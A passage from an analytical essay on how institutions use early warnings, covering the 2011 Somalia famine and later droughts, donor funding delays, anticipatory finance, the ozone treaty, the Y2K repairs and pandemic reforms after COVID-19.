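
Earlier funding could have paid for cash grants, treatment for malnourished children, and the purchase of livestock while they were still healthy enough to sell for a fair price. By August it was too late for much of this. In Bay, a farming region, a day's wage bought 82% less sorghum than in a normal year. Clinics had also been slow to expand treatment, from about 7,500 severely malnourished children a month early in the year to 9,000 in August, when some 190,000 needed it.

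Somalia does not register deaths systematically, so researchers had to estimate the death toll. In *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia*, Checchi and Robinson (2013) put excess deaths between October 2010 and April 2012 at 258,000, about half of them among children under five. They started from about 200 surveys in which households reported recent deaths, and used food prices, fighting, epidemics and the presence of aid to predict death rates for places and months without a survey. They then subtracted the deaths they would have expected if food had remained affordable and hunger had not set off epidemics. Two other ways of setting the expected death rate, which they trusted less, gave totals as low as 143,000.

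Excess deaths began to rise in October 2010 and exceeded 20,000 a month from May to October 2011. At that rate, more than 50,000 people died before the declaration, and over 60,000 more died by the end of October, while the new money was being turned into food and medicine. The United Nations declared the famine over in February 2012, after large-scale aid and a good rainy season.

### Why donors waited for the declaration

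The criteria for famine partly explain the delay. Famine is the highest of five phases on the scale analysts use to classify hunger, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC). ARY News' *Parts of Somalia face famine risk for first time since 2022* gives the criteria for an area: at least a fifth of households are extremely short of food, at least 30% of children are acutely malnourished, and hunger kills two people in every 10,000 each day. In an area of a million people, that means 200 deaths a day. Checchi and Robinson put the normal daily toll for the same number of people in southern Somalia at 50 to 80. A declaration therefore means that people are already dying in large numbers, and donors who wait for one have used up their warning time.

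Bailey interviewed 30 people who worked for donors, aid agencies and warning services, and found that donors responded to deaths and malnutrition much more than to failed rains or rising prices. One donor said that a February 2011 warning of a possible severe crisis was "not useful to unlock resources". Officials had good personal reasons to wait for certainty. If they paid early and no famine came, their superiors could trace the waste to them, and if they did prevent a famine, they would struggle to prove it. Officials who paid late shared the blame with every other donor and were unlikely to be punished.

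Public attention can change these incentives quickly, but it usually comes only once suffering is visible. One aid worker could not persuade a reporter to visit Niger before its 2010 food crisis because there were no "dead cattle and cracked earth" to film. Another interviewee recalled that after television coverage of an emergency, a minister's office asked officials to find something to spend 10 million on by that afternoon.

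Much of the strong late reaction to COVID-19 came from people who feared for themselves. In contrast, the officials who pay for famine relief are in no danger of starving, and the people at risk cannot vote them out, so fear does little to speed up decisions to fund relief, even when famine is close.

Foreign policy delayed the money further. Al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group that the United States had designated a terrorist organisation, controlled the worst-hit areas. Under US law, aid workers risked up to 15 years in prison if their supplies ended up with the group. This was a realistic worry, since UN monitors had reported in 2009 that armed groups were diverting food aid. Funding for southern and central Somalia fell by half between 2008 and 2011, mainly because the United States withdrew support. The US partly relaxed its restrictions only after famine was declared. In Ethiopia, the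 same concern with terrorism had sped aid up. Donors were slow to help the country in 2000 but much faster in 2003, when it had become an ally in the "war on terror".

Al-Shabaab made the crisis worse. The UN World Food Programme (WFP) withdrew from the south in January 2010 after attacks on its staff and reports of aid diversion, and al-Shabaab then banned it. In *The 2011 Famine in Somalia*, Seal and Bailey (2013) add that the group reportedly taxed farmers and restricted the movement of people trying to flee. Seal and Bailey consider the war the main reason the drought became a famine.

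Limited access reduced what more money could have achieved in January, but it does not excuse the decision to wait. The Red Cross, Médecins Sans Frontières and Islamic charities still had permission to work in al-Shabaab's territory, with some restrictions. Agencies also expanded their work quickly after July, when access was no easier, and Bailey credits them with saving many lives. They could probably have done some of this six months earlier with the same permissions.

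### Earlier money in 2017

Somalia's rains failed again in late 2016. Analysts had been warning through the year that a crisis was likely in 2017 if the drought continued, so donors had about as much notice as in 2011, but this time they acted sooner. In June 2016, a British-funded programme began paying cash to the poorest households in some villages after early warnings of trouble, according to CALP, a network of agencies that give aid as cash. It later raised the payments and doubled the number of households. From February 2017, donors released emergency funds and agencies expanded aid much more widely.

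In both the 2011 and 2017 droughts, the *deyr* rains had failed at the end of the previous year. Donors began sending large sums in February in 2017, about five months earlier than in 2011, when they began in late July. But they do not seem to have given much more by the end of the summer than they had in 2011. Watkins (2017), in *How to Free Children Like Samira from Somalia's Cycle of Drought*, puts the 2017 total by early September at $667 million, close to the 2011 figure for 20 August, though the two counts may cover different things. By late October, the 2017 total had reached $1.2 billion.

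One reason for the change was that donors, agencies and the Somali government were determined not to repeat 2011, as Clayton, Ibrahim and Yusuf (2019) found in *The 2017 pre-famine response in Somalia*. Another was that Britain already had a four-year aid programme in Somalia, with partners in place and a reserve it could release quickly, as DuBois, Harvey and Taylor (2018) explain in *Rapid Real-Time Review DFID Somalia Drought Response*. As in Taiwan after SARS, experience of an earlier disaster made the response faster, even without any additional warning.

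Even so, both reviews found that the response should have started on a large scale in 2016. Groupe URD (2019), which reviewed the response across the Horn of Africa, found that donors were still generally unwilling to pay based on a forecast, before measures of suffering rose.

The United Nations did not declare a famine in 2017. DuBois and colleagues think it reasonable to give aid part of the credit but say nobody can prove that it prevented a famine. Somalia also had a functioning, if weak, government by then. Somalis living abroad sent home far more money than donors gave, and families and local businesses helped one another. Aid work was still dangerous, with 130 violent incidents affecting aid organisations in ten months and 15 staff killed. Al-Shabaab still controlled or contested large areas. Better access therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

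During another drought in 2022, analysts projected that 6.6 million people, 39% of the population, would face crisis levels of hunger or worse by the following spring, but again no famine was declared. In a joint statement carried by allAfrica's *Somalie* (2026), UN agencies say that a massive and sustained expansion of aid averted famine despite the worst drought on record. The agencies delivered much of that aid, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the estimates of deaths are consistent with it.

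### Deaths without a famine

*Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024* (Ouchtar, Ali and colleagues, 2026) estimates deaths from the two later droughts using 496 surveys and an updated version of Checchi and Robinson's method. It uses death rates from 2015–16, when there was no drought, as the baseline.

| | 2010–12 | 2017–19 | 2022–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famine declared | Yes | No | No |
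| Months counted | 19 | 30 | 30 |
| Estimated excess deaths | 258,000 | 79,600 | 71,100 |
| 95% interval | 244,000–273,000 | 8,200–129,600 | 28,200–125,100 |
| Average per month | 13,600 | 2,700 | 2,400 |
| Share under five | 52% | 61% | 91% |

The comparison is rough because the 2010–12 estimate covers only the south and centre, and its narrow interval doesn't account for uncertainty about the normal death rate. The later figures also depend on what is taken as normal. With 2020–21 as the baseline, the toll for 2022–24 rises to 104,700. *Drought, armed conflict and population mortality in Somalia, 2014–2018* (Warsame, Frison and Checchi, 2023) had earlier put the 2017–18 toll at only 44,700, over a shorter period. However, even the lowest estimate for 2010–12 is about 7,500 deaths a month, well above the top of the range for either later drought. Deaths were therefore almost certainly lower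 in the later droughts, whatever share of the fall the responses caused.

Some 150,000 people died in two droughts that aid agencies regard as famines averted. The famine threshold is a poor measure of success because it depends on the death rate in one area at one time. In an area of a million people that normally has 50 deaths a day, a drought that raised this to 150 for a year would kill an extra 36,500 people without reaching the famine threshold. If the drought instead raised it to 250 for two months, about 12,000 extra people would die, and the United Nations could declare a famine if the other criteria were met.

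District averages can also hide much higher death rates among some groups. No district in 2022–24 had an estimated death rate above half the famine threshold, but newly displaced people in camps in Mogadishu were dying at a rate of 2.3 per 10,000 a day, which is above the full threshold.

Excess deaths are a better measure, but researchers didn't publish their estimate for the 2022 drought until October 2026. Donors need a faster measure, and child malnutrition is probably the best one because it rises before deaths do. The declaration is still useful for raising money, but if donors treat it as the point at which they must act, they will tend to regard anything less severe as tolerable. Deaths in Somalia rose gradually, while funding rose suddenly in 2011.

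### Paying on a forecast

One remedy is anticipatory action, in which donors set money aside before a crisis and agree on a forecast, a trigger level and a spending plan. When the forecast passes the trigger, agencies receive the money automatically, so no official has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough or take the blame if the rains turn out well. Seal and Bailey recommended such funds after 2011, partly to keep foreign policy out of the decision to release money.

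The financial case looks strong. Bailey cites a study for the British government that modelled droughts in two areas affected in 2011. In Wajir, in Kenya, early action against one drought would cost $85 million and an emergency response $257 million. In southern Ethiopia the figures were $209 million and $1,614 million. If early action made the emergency response unnecessary, the cost-loss rule would justify it whenever the chance of a crisis was above

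$85 million ÷ $257 million ≈ 33%

in Wajir, and above 13% in southern Ethiopia. By mid-March 2011, with one rainy season lost and forecasters expecting another poor one, the chance was almost certainly higher than both. Counting lives as well as money would lower the thresholds further. These savings come from a model, however, and early action in practice may prevent only part of a crisis.

The evidence from the later droughts is more mixed. Ouchtar and colleagues found that deaths rose a few months after measures of drought, hunger and disease did, which leaves time for a trigger to work. But they also note that about as many people died in 2022–24 as in 2017–19, even though data, coordination and response speed had improved. They conclude that better warning and earlier aid are not enough by themselves. That seems right, though the comparison is a little harsh, because by the later drought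 Somalia had nearly 3 million more people and the rains were worse.

Fixed triggers can also be too rigid. DuBois and colleagues advised Britain to act on an analysis of how likely it was to save lives and not to rely on quantitative triggers alone, since people on the ground may notice trouble that doesn't show up in the data. A sensible scheme would let officials release money before a trigger is met but not withhold it once it has been. Bailey suggests paying in stages, starting with measures that would be worthwhile even if the rains came, such as helping herders keep their animals healthy. Keeping early payments small also reduces the money spent on a false alarm.

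Automatic payment removes much of the time lost to doubt and indecision, which accounted for most of the delay in 2011. But it works only if donors have already put money into the fund, and it cannot open roads that al-Shabaab has closed.

### Famine warning in 2025 and 2026

Until 2025, donors could at least count on the forecasts. FEWS NET combines crop reports, market prices and satellite images, and often predicts major crises up to nine months ahead. *U.S. famine warning system comes back, but questions loom* (Emanuel, 2025) reported that FEWS NET went offline in January 2025 after the Trump administration ordered work on foreign aid to stop. The suspension lasted about six months.

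FEWS NET was running again when Somalia's next crisis developed. In an outlook completed in late December, FEWS NET (2025) judged very poor rains in 2026 unlikely but said they would raise concern about famine between June and September. By early 2026, 6.5 million Somalis faced crisis levels of hunger or worse, nearly twice as many as a year before. In May, IPC analysts identified a risk of famine in one district, Burhakaba, if the rains failed, food prices kept rising and aid did not expand. It was the first such finding since 2022.

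Donors reacted much less than they had in 2017. When UN agencies publicised the Burhakaba finding, their 2026 appeal for Somalia was 15.2% funded. The United States, once the largest donor, had suspended aid in January after accusing Somali officials of seizing food and destroying a WFP warehouse. It announced that food distribution would resume later that month, but by March the WFP was giving emergency food to about 600,000 people, down from 2.2 million in early 2025, according to allAfrica's *Somalia* (2026). Jeremy Konyndyk, a former US aid official, says in NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) that the number had fallen to 350,000 by August, on half rations.

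FEWS NET then stopped updating its reports on Somalia during the summer, and in August its regular briefing on food needs left out Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen, all countries where the administration had cut aid. Konyndyk believes officials did not want their own analysts "documenting the damage of their own decisions". The State Department told NPR that coverage had always varied with need, access, cost and policy priorities, and promised that reporting on the three countries would resume in September. Whatever the motive, a government that both funds the warnings and decides whether to act on them can withhold a warning that would embarrass it.

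In September, IPC analysts found a new risk of famine in Somalia, among displaced people around the city of Baidoa, if El Niño brought extreme floods. *Baidoa famine risk eases* (Williams, 2026) reports that by late November the floods had not come and the analysts no longer considered famine an immediate risk there. Malnutrition in the camps was still critical, and 5.3 million people across the country faced crisis levels of hunger or worse.

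Analysts based the Baidoa warning on a plausible worst case that included flooding. The risk eased because that flooding did not happen, but donors might mistake the warning for a false alarm. Two UN agencies still placed Somalia among the five hunger crises of greatest concern that month. Food and nutrition aid to those five places fell by about 62% between 2022 and 2025, according to Mediafax's *Avertisment ONU*.

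## The ozone layer and the year 2000 computer problem: years of warning that were used

Donors who waited for a famine declaration in 2011 wasted months of warning. In the late twentieth century, governments and companies had years of warning about two technological dangers: gases used in spray cans and refrigerators were destroying the ozone layer, and many computers could not handle dates after 1999. They averted most of the harm from both. People who hope governments will control AI in time sometimes cite these cases as proof that institutions can act early.

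### From the ozone forecast to the Montreal Protocol

Ozone is a form of oxygen, and a layer of it high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) threatened this layer because they were so stable. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift upwards for years until ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine (Cl). The chlorine then destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

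Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so it can go on to destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, and the chemical industry disputed the theory.

The United States nevertheless acted on this forecast within four years. Many shoppers stopped buying sprays, Oregon passed a ban in 1975, and the federal government banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway introduced similar bans. Spray cans were the largest use of CFCs and the easiest to give up, since manufacturers could switch to pumps or to cheaper propellants such as butane.

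Progress then stalled. Refrigerators, foams and electronics cleaning used more CFCs every year, and by the mid-1980s world production was climbing back towards its earlier peak. The forecast had also become less alarming, because between 1979 and 1984 the US National Research Council lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16% to between 2% and 4%. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had stopped looking for substitutes. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on production.

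Two months later, three British scientists reported that October ozone levels over their Antarctic research station had fallen by more than a third. They could see the change because records there went back to the 1950s. The World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch* dates the worldwide system of ozone measurements to 1957, long before anyone suspected CFCs. The forecasts had not predicted the ozone hole because their models left out chemical reactions on the icy clouds that form over Antarctica in winter.

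On 16 September 1987, 28 months after the British report, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. It required richer countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999.

### The forecast, the hole and the substitutes

Governments took 13 years from the first usable sign of danger to agree on limits for ozone-depleting chemicals, too late to prevent the ozone hole. The treaty did follow the hole's discovery quickly, and *Towards defining an environmental investment universe within planetary boundaries* describes the hole as a sudden and unexpected event that met with a "speedy human response". The same article puts the crossing of the chemical threshold for the hole in the early 1980s. To stay below it, countries would probably have had to give up nearly all CFCs within a few years of Molina and Rowland's paper, based on theory alone. The treaty still averted much greater harm. In a 2009 simulation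 led by the NASA scientist Paul Newman, production of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by 3% a year without a treaty, and two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065.

The spray-can bans and the Vienna Convention were responses to the forecast, since both came before anyone had published evidence of the hole. It is less clear how much the hole contributed to the 1987 treaty. Scientists had not yet established its cause, and some thought it might be natural. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later maintained that the negotiators had relied on the global forecasts and not on the hole. Aircraft measurements tying the hole to chlorine came out two weeks after the treaty was adopted. Still, a hole the size of a continent probably influenced the negotiators, if only by showing that the reassuring models of 1984 could be badly wrong.

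The ozone hole clearly influenced the response after 1987. In March 1988 a scientific review confirmed that chlorine was the main cause and found that ozone had thinned over the northern hemisphere too. Days later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. By 1992 the richer countries had agreed to replace the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 1996.

Which uses of ozone-depleting chemicals ended first depended on whether substitutes were available. The same forecast applied to every use of CFCs, but in the 1970s governments banned only the use that manufacturers could replace cheaply. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) notes that aircraft still carry halon 1301, an ozone-depleting gas that puts out fires, because nobody has found an effective alternative.

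The threat of regulation helped to produce the CFC substitutes that made stricter regulation possible. In 1986 DuPont said that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation made the investment worthwhile. They would cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were legal. A ban would create a market for them, and the large chemical companies were best placed to supply it.

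The action was also cheap compared with the harm. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. By the cost-loss rule, the treaty was worthwhile if the chance that the science was right was above

$21 billion ÷ $3,600 billion ≈ 0.6%

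Even if the United States had been the only country to cut CFCs, its estimated benefit was about $1.4 trillion, and the threshold would have been 1.5%. The country therefore had a reason to act whatever others did, which is unusual for a global environmental problem. The benefits depend on how one values lives saved many decades later, but the conclusion would hold even if they were a tenth as large.

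### A treaty designed to tighten

The 1987 limits were too weak to stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. The negotiators had expected to revise them and wrote a procedure for doing so into the treaty. Expert panels assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years, and governments then review the limits. A two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, and the change binds every member without new ratification. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which each country ratifies for itself.

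This procedure shortens the response time. When the evidence against CFCs grew stronger, governments did not have to negotiate a new treaty or wait for dozens of parliaments to ratify it. They agreed in London in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and two years later in Copenhagen they moved the date forward to 1996.

Other provisions gave countries reasons to join. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so countries that stayed out lost access to markets. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them pay to stop using CFCs. According to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, governments agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for the fund over the next three years, including $335 million unspent from earlier years.

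The Secretariat says that countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, 92 years after the first warning, according to the 2022 scientific assessment cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Those dates may change with the next full assessment, which is due at the end of 2026 according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) already puts the hole's recovery in the 2070s.

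The size of the hole in any one year is a poor measure of the treaty's effect, because it varies so much with the weather. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the 2026 hole to unusually powerful winds around Antarctica. That hole averaged about 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season, and could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their 2000 peak.

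The tightening works only for emissions that governments have chosen to control. Scientists monitoring the air caught one breach of the existing rules early, when they found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, were higher than reported production could explain. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* estimated a delay of about two years if manufacturers had put much of the gas into foam, which leaks it slowly, and then took ten years to stop.

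An exemption in the treaty has proved harder to deal with. The limits do not apply to ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up to make other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that production would fall. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, put the share that escapes at about 3.6%, seven times what negotiators assumed. This use of the chemicals grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Reimann and colleagues estimate that the emissions could delay recovery outside the polar regions by 6 to 11 years. Governments have an established procedure and good evidence, but they postponed a decision in November 2025. Here, companies would have to change profitable processes for a benefit few people would notice.

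### A fault with a known date

The harm from the year 2000 problem, often called Y2K, had a known date. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, published by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem in February 1999, traces the fault to the 1950s and 1960s, when computer memory was so expensive that programmers stored years as two digits. They expected owners to replace the programs long before 2000, but many owners kept them.

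A program of this kind works out the age of someone born in 1965 by subtracting 65 from the last two digits of the current year. In 1999 it gets 99 − 65 = 34, which is correct. In 2000 it gets 0 − 65 = −65. The program might then refuse a pension, reject a payment or stop running.

Programmers knew several remedies, none of which required new science. They could rewrite every year with four digits, which was thorough but slow. They could have the program read low numbers, such as 00 to 29, as years after 2000. Or they could set the computer's clock back, often by 28 years so that the days of the week still matched the dates. The difficulty was finding every date in millions of programs and testing the repairs before a fixed deadline.

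Each organisation had to repair its own systems, while governments mainly pressed them to act and coordinated the work. In 1996 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan commissioned a study of the problem and urged President Bill Clinton to put someone in charge of the federal effort. Clinton later set up a council under John Koskinen, which brought government agencies and industries together to share information. Officials also made delay embarrassing long before it became dangerous. Congressman Stephen Horn graded federal agencies every quarter, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, acted against brokers who failed to report whether they were ready.

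Even so, much of the work came late. Ten months before the deadline, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported that national emergency planning was only beginning and that many company boards regarded the problem as a technical matter for somebody else. The committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), estimates that the United States spent $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. The total was about 1% of the country's annual output. The consultancy Gartner had estimated the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion.

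### Did the repairs avert a disaster?

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Some Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies charged customers twice, a spy satellite system worked less well and a futures exchange in Hong Kong had an outage. Organisations corrected most of the faults quickly. Sceptics concluded that the danger had been exaggerated, while people who had worked on the repairs pointed out that successful repairs would also have led to few failures.

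Both sides have some evidence. The Senate committee concluded that the spending was necessary, but it recorded a large forecasting error about embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as pumps and medical devices. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2% to 3% of them to fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 suggested a failure rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. The most frightening predictions, of power cuts and failing water supplies, had relied heavily on these chips failing. The forecasts for ordinary business software were better founded, since anyone could set a test computer's clock forward and see what an unrepaired program did.

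Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reports Horn's argument that the federal money was well spent because private companies had also spent heavily, and their boards would not have allowed waste. This is weak evidence because private companies can overreact for the same reasons as officials. Managers could have lost their jobs or faced lawsuits if their systems failed, but faced only a few awkward questions if they spent too much. They also took advice from consultants who earned money from repairs.

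A better test is to look at those who did little to prepare. According to Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, the Senate committee had expected the most serious effects abroad and was especially worried about Russian nuclear power and missile systems. But countries that had prepared late also had little disruption. In the United States, one estimate put the number of small firms that made no repairs at about 1.5 million. On the first working day of 2000, the federal Small Business Administration received around 40 calls about computer trouble, roughly the usual number.

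If preparation had been all that stood between the world and disaster, these countries and firms should have suffered badly. They didn't, so the worst predictions were almost certainly wrong. But the comparison can't show how much of the $100 billion was wasted, because the groups differed in more than their preparation:

- Countries that prepared less also tended to depend less on computers, and the committee admitted that it knew little about how automated their power and telephone systems were.
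- Many of them made repairs in the last two months of 1999 or set their clocks back, so they were less unprepared than they looked.
- Small firms mostly used standard software that its makers had already corrected, and their banks and electricity suppliers had made repairs of their own.
- Some organisations had extra staff on hand, or switched to manual operation for the night, and so kept small faults from spreading.

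The record of failures is also incomplete. On the official international website, 32 countries reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, said many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. But governments can't hide a national power cut, so under-reporting casts much more doubt on the count of small faults than on the finding that there were no large ones.

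Without the repairs, banks, benefit offices and large companies would probably have had many costly failures, but not a general collapse. Some of the money was surely wasted, and some bought new equipment that firms would have needed within a few years anyway. The decision to spend should be judged by what people knew when they made it. If leaving the computers alone could have cost 5% of a year's output, the cost-loss rule would justify spending 1% on repairs if the chance of that loss was above 20%. That was not an unreasonable guess in 1998, when experts were predicting that one chip in forty would fail. Most of the money had been spent by the time better tests were available.

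The ozone response is easier to judge than the year 2000 repairs, because chemists can calculate what more CFCs would have done, and the hole shows what a smaller amount did. In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) tested whether the pattern of recovery matches the decline in ozone-depleting chemicals or could be due to natural variation, and found that it matches the decline. Nobody can run a similar test on the computers of 1999, because their owners repaired or replaced them.

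The late repairs are also some of the best evidence for the threshold claim. Countries that had neglected the problem for years reacted strongly in the last two months, and that was enough. However, the committee explains that these countries worked faster because they could copy methods from countries that had started earlier. If every country had waited until November 1999, none would have had tested methods to copy.

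### Was it the warning time or the easy remedy?

By the time governments and companies acted decisively on the two problems, people agreed on the causes and had remedies they could afford, and few of them gained from delay. Perhaps any reasonable amount of warning would have been enough under those conditions.

The history of CFCs suggests that agreement on the cause and good substitutes mattered more than additional years of warning. Governments had plenty of warning between 1978 and 1985 but did little, because the cause was in dispute and the remaining uses of CFCs had no good substitutes. When those two things changed, they agreed on a full phase-out within five years. The response to climate change suggests the same. Scientists were warning governments about carbon dioxide by the late 1970s, and many of the governments that signed the Montreal Protocol have since signed climate treaties.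 Global emissions kept rising for decades afterwards, because fossil fuels were much harder to replace than CFCs and many companies and countries depended on the income from selling them.

The cause of the year 2000 problem and its remedy had been clear since the 1970s, but most owners of faulty programs waited until the last few years to repair them. Part of this delay was sensible, because a program that would be scrapped in 1990 did not need repair. The delay was also fairly safe, because the number of faulty programs grew slowly and thousands of organisations could repair their own at the same time. A government that waited for the same share of the time available in an epidemic would have lost control of it.

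Warning time was still necessary in both cases. DuPont needed about five years to develop substitutes and could not have done it in five weeks, however great the alarm. Large banks needed years to search and test their software. Governments also used the time to create some of the favourable conditions. Scientific assessments settled the argument about the cause of ozone loss, the prospect of a ban made substitutes profitable, and the fund made participation affordable for poorer countries. If governments had instead waited for a cheap remedy to appear, it might have taken a long time.

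## After COVID-19: whether one pandemic prepared governments for the next

The ozone treaty became stricter as evidence of the damage grew. COVID-19 gave governments far harsher evidence. Besides the deaths, it cost the world economy more than $10 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system*. The pandemic was both a catastrophe and a warning that a later virus could spread as easily and kill a larger share of the people it infects.

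Since 2021, governments have responded to COVID-19 mostly by attempting reforms that would help them react faster to the next outbreak, rather than reforms that would make one less likely. By December 2026, some of these faster-response reforms were unfinished, and the United States had abandoned others.

### A treaty that nobody can sign yet

In December 2021 the members of the WHO agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty, and on 20 May 2025 they adopted the Pandemic Agreement. The WHO describes it as legally binding, but it doesn't bind any country yet. Countries can't sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogens, and 60 of them must then ratify it. They missed their first deadline for the annex, in May 2026. Another two weeks of talks ended on 13 November without a final text, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026). The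 new target is May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

Under the annex, a country that found a dangerous new pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data, and companies that used them would have to provide benefits in return. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would give the WHO access to about 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests as they made them. They would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices.

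KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo'* (2026) explains the dispute, though its headline wrongly says the treaty is signed. Richer countries want scientists to be able to use the data immediately, as they could when Chinese researchers published the coronavirus genome in January 2020. Poorer countries remember how long they waited for vaccines, and some want users to register and sign contracts before seeing any data. Both sides are worried about response time, but richer countries focus on how long it takes to design a vaccine, and poorer countries on how long it takes for doses to arrive.

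In September 2026 negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories and databases would take part. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the WHO, told delegates in November that the real deadline was the next pandemic. Until there is an annex, sharing depends largely on goodwill, which has failed before. In 2007 Indonesia withheld bird flu samples because it expected that it couldn't afford the resulting vaccines, and countries took four years to agree on rules for sharing influenza viruses.

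The United States will probably not take part. Its withdrawal from the WHO took effect on 22 January 2026, a year after President Donald Trump ordered it, partly over the organisation's handling of COVID-19. The US had been the largest donor, and the WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion. The US also rejected amendments to the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting outbreaks. The amendments took effect for most other countries in September 2025 and are the main international legal reform that governments have completed since COVID-19. They added a formal "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm than the one the WHO declared in January 2020.

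### Vaccines in 100 days

Regulators first approved a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after the virus's genome became public. In 2021 the G7 group of rich countries endorsed a goal of reducing this to 100 days. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccine development, leads the effort. Most of the time saved would come from advance work, such as testing prototype vaccines against each family of viruses so that developers need only adapt one when a new virus appears. mRNA vaccines suit this plan because they carry genetic instructions for a piece of the virus, and a factory can switch to new instructions quickly.

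The earlier example of a population of 10 million, in which fear holds deaths at about 71 a day, gives an idea of what the goal is worth. Waiting 226 fewer days would save

71 × 226 ≈ 16,000 lives

if people got the vaccine as soon as regulators approved it. But 100 days is still far too slow to replace restrictions. An epidemic that doubled every three days would have time for 33 doublings, enough to infect everyone many times over. A faster vaccine shortens the period for which a late strong reaction has to last, and governments would still have to react.

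No pandemic has yet tested the 100-day goal, and the United States has withdrawn much of its support for the technology best suited to it. In May 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) cancelled awards worth $766 million to Moderna for mRNA vaccines against bird flu and other pandemic influenza. In August it began winding down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections. Protection against catching COVID-19 did fade within months, but protection against death lasted longer. In a new pandemic, how quickly a vaccine could be made would matter more than how long immunity lasts.

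HHS had already promised $500 million for vaccines based on whole inactivated viruses, an older method, in the hope that one vaccine could protect against many strains. If that works, it could be better than a vaccine developed quickly once an outbreak begins, because people could be immune beforehand. But it is still being researched, while the mRNA method has already worked in a pandemic. CEPI later offered Moderna up to $54 million for a late-stage trial of its bird flu vaccine, about 7% of the amount HHS had cancelled.

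### Detecting outbreaks and deciding what to do

Governments have also paid for better surveillance. The WHO opened a centre for outbreak intelligence in Berlin in 2021, and in 2022 the World Bank and the WHO helped set up the Pandemic Fund, which pays for laboratories, surveillance and training in poorer countries. The fund awarded $885 million in its first two rounds of grants, but the World Bank and the WHO had estimated that poorer countries needed about $10.5 billion more from abroad every year. In its budget for 2026, the US Congress gave the CDC's pathogen-sequencing programme its first funding increase since 2023, according to the American Society for Microbiology.

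Britain had enough warning in the autumn of 2020 but decided too slowly, so its reforms to decision-making may matter more than new instruments. In its reply of 25 March, the UK Government (2026) broadly agreed with the 19 recommendations in Hallett's second report. In a future pandemic, the crisis committee COBRA would manage the first phase. A Cabinet Office taskforce would then take over, normally with one committee of ministers to set the strategy and another to carry it out. The government also agreed to arrange cover for a prime minister who is unable to work, as Johnson was when he was in hospital in April 2020.

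The government rejected or postponed other recommendations. It would not make assessments of the effect on children compulsory because it feared officials would treat them as a formality. It also would not commit to a standard level of parliamentary scrutiny for emergency powers, though it promised to review the main emergency law by March 2027.

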